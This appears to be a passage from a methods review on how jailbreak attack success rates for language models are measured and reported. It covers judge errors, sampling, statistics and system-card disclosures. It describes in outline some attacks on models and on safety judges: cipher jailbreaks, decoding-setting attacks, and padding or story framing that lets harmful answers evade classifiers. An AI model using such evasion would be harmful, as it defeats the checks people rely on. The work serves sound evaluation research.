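Requiring two judges to agree lowers the number of prompts counted as successes, but that number may still be unreliable. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rescored 12 million stored answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, 30,000 for each of 400 prompts. With the HarmBench classifier alone, two prompts had no successful answer. Requiring a second judge to agree raised that number to 23, which lowered the ASR from 99.5% to 94.3%. Neither figure is good evidence of how many prompts can produce harmful answers, because with this many answers per prompt, independent false positives at a rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to flag 95% of prompts that never produce a harmful answer.

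### Long answers and gibberish

If judges were more likely to label long answers harmful, a wordy model would look less safe than a terse one. Some judges do favour longer answers in general comparisons. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges chose the better of two answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety. GPT-4o-mini favoured the longer answer 11 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B 10 points more, while two smaller models favoured it slightly less.

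The evidence from safety judging alone is weaker. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reworded answers to make them longer without changing their meaning, then asked 11 judges which of two models was safer. This moved the models' win rates by less than 2.5 points. Adding an apology to the start of an answer had a much stronger effect, and GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged the apologetic version safer than an otherwise identical answer. This bias would lead a judge to miss harm in answers that refuse first and then comply.

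A correlation between answer length and verdicts can't show whether length itself affects the verdict. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, answers that failed were generally longer than those that passed. The paper, which used parents' labels to check its automatic judges, attributes this to failing answers often engaging at length with a risky request. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found no sign that longer refusals got better safety scores, but 96.3% of its 998 refusals had the best possible score, which left little room for a difference.

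To separate the two explanations, a tester can have people and automatic judges score the same answers and estimate whether length affects the two sets of scores differently. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical model that estimates the judge's bias and the quantity of interest together.

Judges can also miss more harmful answers when the answers are longer. Eiras and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 94% as they added more harmless text to the end of answers. Another judge, WildGuard, missed every harmful answer when they appended a long harmless one. They designed these additions as attacks on the judge, so ordinary wordiness should cause fewer misses. But retelling the answers as stories, without trying to fool the judge, still raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 12% to 36%. A model that puts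 harmful content in a long story may therefore look safer than it is.

Unlike phrase matching, StrongREJECT seems fairly resistant to incoherent answers. The ASR of Llama 3.1 8B fell sharply at temperatures where its answers became incoherent, but it should have stayed high or risen if StrongREJECT had scored gibberish as harmful. StrongREJECT may still misjudge half-coherent text. *GuidedBench* (2025) lists some readable answers that can mislead judges, including ones that merely rephrase the request or misunderstand it.

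Incoherent answers could also distort tests of defences. Circuit breakers can make a model produce meaningless text instead of a harmful answer. According to Beyer and colleagues, the Best-of-N researchers found that judges made more false positives on models with this protection than on ordinary ones. Tests may therefore understate how well such a defence works, and the judge has to classify more nonsense as the tester samples more answers.

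## What a safety benchmark should report

Suppose one developer reports an ASR of 5% for its model and a rival reports 12%. To conclude that the first model is safer, we need the two percentages to estimate comparable quantities and to do so accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these requirements conceptual coherence and measurement validity, and argue that an ASR comparison is meaningful when it meets both.

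### When two success rates are comparable

To check for conceptual coherence, readers need to know what each tester meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating this as a threat model that specifies which answers count as successes, what range of requests attackers would make, and what attackers know and can change. The tester must also state how they combine several answers to one request into a single result.

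A 2023 attack by Huang, Gupta and colleagues changes only the decoding settings. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established method that searches for a jailbreak prompt. For each request, their attack drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 answers for the judge. The prompt search had only one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, so the two figures can't show which method is more effective. A fairer test would also give the prompt search 392 attempts, for example by testing 392 of the 500 prompts it goes through.

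Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers per request under each of the 49 decoding settings, using two Llama 2 models. The attack success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. The decoding settings helped the attacker mainly by making repeated attempts more varied.

Giving the baseline fewer attempts than the jailbreak causes the same problem. One published comparison gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but tried each unchanged request only once, with a 31% success rate on Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model each unchanged request 50 times at temperature 2, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once, close to the 88% reported for the best jailbreak. The two figures come from different judges, and 50 answers at such a high temperature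 give a judge many chances to mistake gibberish for harm. Even so, a benchmark should give the baseline as many attempts as the jailbreak.

Measurements can be invalid even when they target the same quantity, for example because some of the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities in that comparison was one a model clearly couldn't answer without breaking OpenAI's policy.

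A judge's error rates can also differ between models. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, so Chouldechova and colleagues ask for the judge's performance on each model and each jailbreak.

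### Where the recommendations conflict

Beyer and colleagues give the most detailed advice on settings. They recommend that testers sample several answers under realistic conditions, judge each one in full, and keep single-attempt results separate from results over many attempts. They also advise at least two widely used judges and a human check of about 100 answers for every new jailbreak or defence.

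Larsen recommends sampling more answers per request at higher temperatures, so that the result matches the majority label more than 97% of the time. The recommended number is one at temperature 0, three at 0.3, and five at 0.7 or 1.0. The study sampled only five answers per request and took the majority label from them, so the recommendation of five only reflects the size of the study.

The right number of answers per request depends more on the quantity being measured than on the temperature. One answer per request is enough to estimate the average per-query rate if there are many requests, but five are far too few to estimate ASR@50. Larsen's rule suits a tester who wants a reliable label for each request, such as a developer deciding which refusals to fix.

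*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) addresses the jailbreak's settings rather than the model's. Many jailbreaks come in several versions, and papers often report only the best one. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting every version's ASR, the best and average ASR, and the union, which is the share of requests that at least one version breaks. This takes little extra work, because a team that reports its best version has already generated the answers for the others.

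One of their tests used 36 versions of a jailbreak that teaches the model a substitute alphabet. On Mistral 7B, the best version succeeded on 81% of 100 requests and the average version on 16%, while at least one version succeeded on every request. They conclude that reporting only the best version understates the threat. But the combined result allows the attacker 36 attempts per request and the best version's result allows only one, which is the kind of mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. It also gives the judge 36 chances per request to make a false positive. A fair control would draw 36 answers per request from the best version.

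The average also depends on which versions the tester chose. Six of the 36 versions did much better than the rest, with an average ASR of 66%. Those six left every letter unchanged, so the code did nothing. A baseline of unchanged requests would show how much the rest of the method contributed.

Which jailbreak looks best can depend on the number of attempts each one gets. On the older open model Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared a fictional scenario that got one answer per request with a rewriting method that got up to 25. The fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of the requests and rewriting on 64%. With a limit of five answers each, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The new limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the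 number of attempts, which would show the number of attempts at which one method overtakes another.

### The case for greedy decoding

With greedy decoding, a benchmark of 500 requests needs only 500 answers, one per prompt. Another team can rerun the prompts and compare the texts line by line, which makes mistakes such as a wrong chat format easier to find. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both set the temperature to 0, so a benchmark that drops greedy decoding produces results that aren't directly comparable with theirs. A company that builds on a model may also choose temperature 0 for its product, in which case the greedy answer is the realistic one.

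A greedy run can also be less noisy than a sampled one. For 100 requests in the same proportions as the earlier mixed set of ten prompts, the standard error of the ASR is 3.0 points with one greedy answer per request and 3.7 points with one sampled answer. But the greedy result centres on 10% instead of the true 16.4%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering correctly varies across questions, spread evenly between one third and one. Sampled answers score 67% on average, but greedy answers score 75%, because the chance of a correct answer is above one half for three quarters of the questions.

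As a sensible compromise, Nguyen and colleagues propose using deterministic decoding as a control but not as the only test. A benchmark can report a greedy ASR beside the sampled one by generating one extra answer per request. The greedy ASR can then be compared with older results, provided the requests, the judge and the token limit also match.

### More requests or more answers

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The uncertainty in an average score then has two sources. Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, so a different sample of requests would give a different ASR. The model's answers to any one request also vary. With n requests and m answers to each,

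variance of the measured ASR = (B + W/m) ÷ n

B is the variance of the per-query rates across requests. W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance within a request. The standard error is the square root of the result, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the ASR.

In the mixed set, B is 0.072 and W is 0.065. A tester who can afford 1,000 answers could divide them in several ways:

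| Requests × answers to each | Standard error for the wider pool | Standard error for these requests only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 200 × 5 | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 × 10 | 2.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 × 50 | 6.1 points | 0.8 points |

For a fixed total number of answers, spreading them over more requests always gives a better estimate of ASR@1 for the wider pool. With only 100 requests, the standard error would be 2.7 points even with unlimited answers. If the reader cares only about the requests on the list, the variance between requests (B) drops out, and how the answers are divided among them makes no difference.

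A tester who treats ten answers to each of 100 requests as 1,000 independent results would report a standard error of 1.2 points instead of 2.8. Answers to the same request form a cluster, and so do rewordings of one request. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The simplest remedy for repeated answers is to calculate one score per request, then the standard error across requests. This also works for ASR@k.

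Extra answers are more useful when two models take the same test. The tester can subtract one model's rate from the other's on each request, so that requests which are hard or easy for both models largely cancel out. Suppose a second model has half the mixed-set rate on every request, for a true ASR of 8.2%, and the tester uses 100 requests in those proportions. The true difference is 8.2 points, and its standard error depends on the method:

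| Comparison of the two models | One answer per request | Ten answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ASRs only | 4.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Request by request | 3.7 points | 1.7 points |

Comparing overall ASRs with one answer per request gives a difference of only 1.8 standard errors, which chance could explain. Sampling ten answers per request and comparing the results request by request raises the difference to 4.7 standard errors.

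Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in real tests of ability. When he compared pairs of models on the mathematics test MATH500, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much standard error as sampling the answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, comparing models question by question and averaging over many answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The gain may differ in safety tests, where most per-query rates are close to zero and answers to many requests hardly vary.

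Drawing more than k answers per request also lowers the standard error of ASR@k. With 100 requests in the mixed-set proportions, the standard error of ASR@50 is 4.4 points if the tester draws exactly 50 answers to each, and 3.0 points if the tester draws 100 and uses the stored-answer estimator.

### What zero harmful answers can show

If none of 100 sampled answers is harmful, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. Beyer and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which covers the true rates that could reasonably have produced the observed count. In this case, the 95% upper limit is about 3%.

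At a rate of 3%, a million such queries would produce about 30,000 harmful answers. A model with a rate of one in 10,000 would pass the same test 99% of the time and give about 100 harmful answers per million queries. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, a tester would need about three million answers, none of them harmful. The limit is also higher if the judge misses some harmful answers. If it catches only 90% of them, the 3% limit becomes 3.3%.

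The scope of the bound also depends on which requests the answers came from. One hundred answers to a single request bound the success rate for that request alone. If each answer comes from a different request, they bound the average rate over the pool of requests sampled, but give little information about any one request. Both bounds apply only to future queries that resemble those in the test, and real attackers may write better prompts.

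### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, already follows some of the recommendations. For one jailbreak test with a fixed set of prompts, OpenAI reports the share of attacks the model refused, with 95% intervals. In another, automated attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns. OpenAI plots how often the model avoids giving unsafe help across all n attempts, which is 100% minus the ASR@n, so readers can see how protection weakens as attackers make more attempts.

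The jailbreak section doesn't report the temperature, the token limit or the judge's error rate. It also doesn't state how many answers the model gave to each fixed prompt, so readers can't tell whether the reported intervals account for variation between sampled answers as well as variation from the choice of prompts.

Attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models do worse on the test for that reason. A new model that was equally vulnerable to different prompts would look safer. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those prompts came from the same process, part of the 32.5-point gap reflects how OpenAI chose them. The multi-turn test is better evidence of improvement, because OpenAI kept that test's attackers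 out of training and they can adjust to each model.

For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, OpenAI instead reports the share of individual indirect attacks that the model resisted, which was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. If every attack had the same independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The true figure could be much lower if the successes come from a few weak cases, and a curve like the one for jailbreaks would show whether it is.

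OpenAI also warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, datasets and judges change. It reports new scores for the earlier models in its comparisons. Rerunning the older models is the right solution, although they may have changed since their release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic notes which of the two each test used and reports single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its results, so a benchmark should report separate rates for claude.ai users and for companies that use the model without those instructions.

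### A reporting table

The items below would let a reader work out what an ASR estimates and in which direction it may be wrong.

| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | The user or attacker the ASR describes, the number of attempts, and what counts as success | The same answers can give a low ASR@1 and a high ASR@50 |
| System | Model version, system prompt, chat format, numerical precision and any filters | Small technical choices can move the ASR by many points |
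| Decoding settings | Temperature, top-k and top-p, and how they differ from the product's defaults | They determine how often rare harmful answers appear |
| Seeds | How the seed changes between answers, and the median share of distinct answers | A fixed seed can turn 100 attempts into one |
| Token limits | Separate limits for the model's reasoning, its answer and the judge's input | Any of the three can hide the harmful part |
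| Answers cut off | The share that reached a limit before the end-of-turn token | It bounds the error from truncation |
| Success rates | ASR@1 and ASR@k, the answers drawn per request, and 95% intervals calculated across requests | Readers can separate frequent failures from rare ones |
| Judge | Version, instructions, threshold and temperature, with error rates for each model and jailbreak | Unequal errors can create or hide a difference between models |
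| Mixed and empty answers | The rule for answers that change course, and the number left empty by a token limit | An empty answer is neither a refusal nor a success |
| Baseline | Results for unchanged requests with the same settings and number of attempts | It separates the jailbreak's effect from that of repetition |
| Stored outputs | Every prompt and answer, with its label and its reason for stopping | Others can apply a new judge or compare models request by request |

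Beyer and colleagues measured how system details affect the attack success rate (ASR) of one jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. Reasonable choices of chat format, numerical precision and permitted characters gave ASRs between 71% and 85%, and leaving out the system prompt lowered the ASR to 47%.

Seeds are easy to report incompletely. Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 for their main benchmark and say that their 100-answer experiment kept the other decoding settings. If every answer had used that seed, the 100 answers to a request would have been nearly identical. The answers varied in their results, so the seed must have changed, but another team couldn't reproduce the run from that description.

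Storing the outputs saves the most work later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Publishing successful jailbreaks and harmful answers is risky, so benchmark developers can publish the label for each answer and share the texts only with researchers who need them. The labels are enough to recalculate ASR@k and its interval, or to compare two models request by request.

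### A cheap version and a full version

A small team can report every item in the table. The work required depends mainly on how many answers the team generates. The two versions below each test one model on one set of 500 prompts. Their margins assume the proportions of the mixed set and a judge that makes no mistakes.

| | Cheap version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | One to each prompt, and nine more to 100 of them | 100 to each prompt |
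| Greedy control | None | One to each prompt |
| Total generated answers | 1,400 | 50,500 |
| 95% margin for ASR@1 | ±3.2 points | ±2.4 points |
| 95% margin for ASR@k | ±10 points for ASR@10 | ±2.6 points for ASR@50 |
| Human check | 100 answers | Several hundred, including all answers to some prompts |

If the prompts contain a jailbreak, adding an equal number of answers to the unmodified requests as a baseline doubles these totals. The lower-compute version can include a greedy decoding control, which requires another 500 answers.

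The full version needs 36 times as many answers as the cheap version but reduces the margin of error for ASR@1 by only a quarter. A tester who wants to know how often a single attempt succeeds would do better to spend the money on more requests. The extra answers are worthwhile for ASR@50, which the cheap version can't measure directly.

In either version, the human check should include a random sample of all answers and a larger share of those the judge flagged. On a model that refuses nearly everything, 100 random answers might contain only two or three flagged ones, too few to estimate the judge's precision. A tester who checks 100 flagged answers and confirms 80 as harmful can estimate that precision at between about 71% and 87%. The full version also needs complete batches, so that testers can check whether the judge's false positives cluster.

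Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests are useful. Fifty requests are enough to show that a new jailbreak works if it raises the ASR from near zero to 90%, and cheap experiments let university teams try more ideas. They suggest that each benchmark include a small fixed subset for these tests and reserve the full list for headline claims. They also want reviewers to reject papers that ignore these standards, since otherwise a team that reports a carefully measured 40% will compete with one that reports 90% from its best settings.
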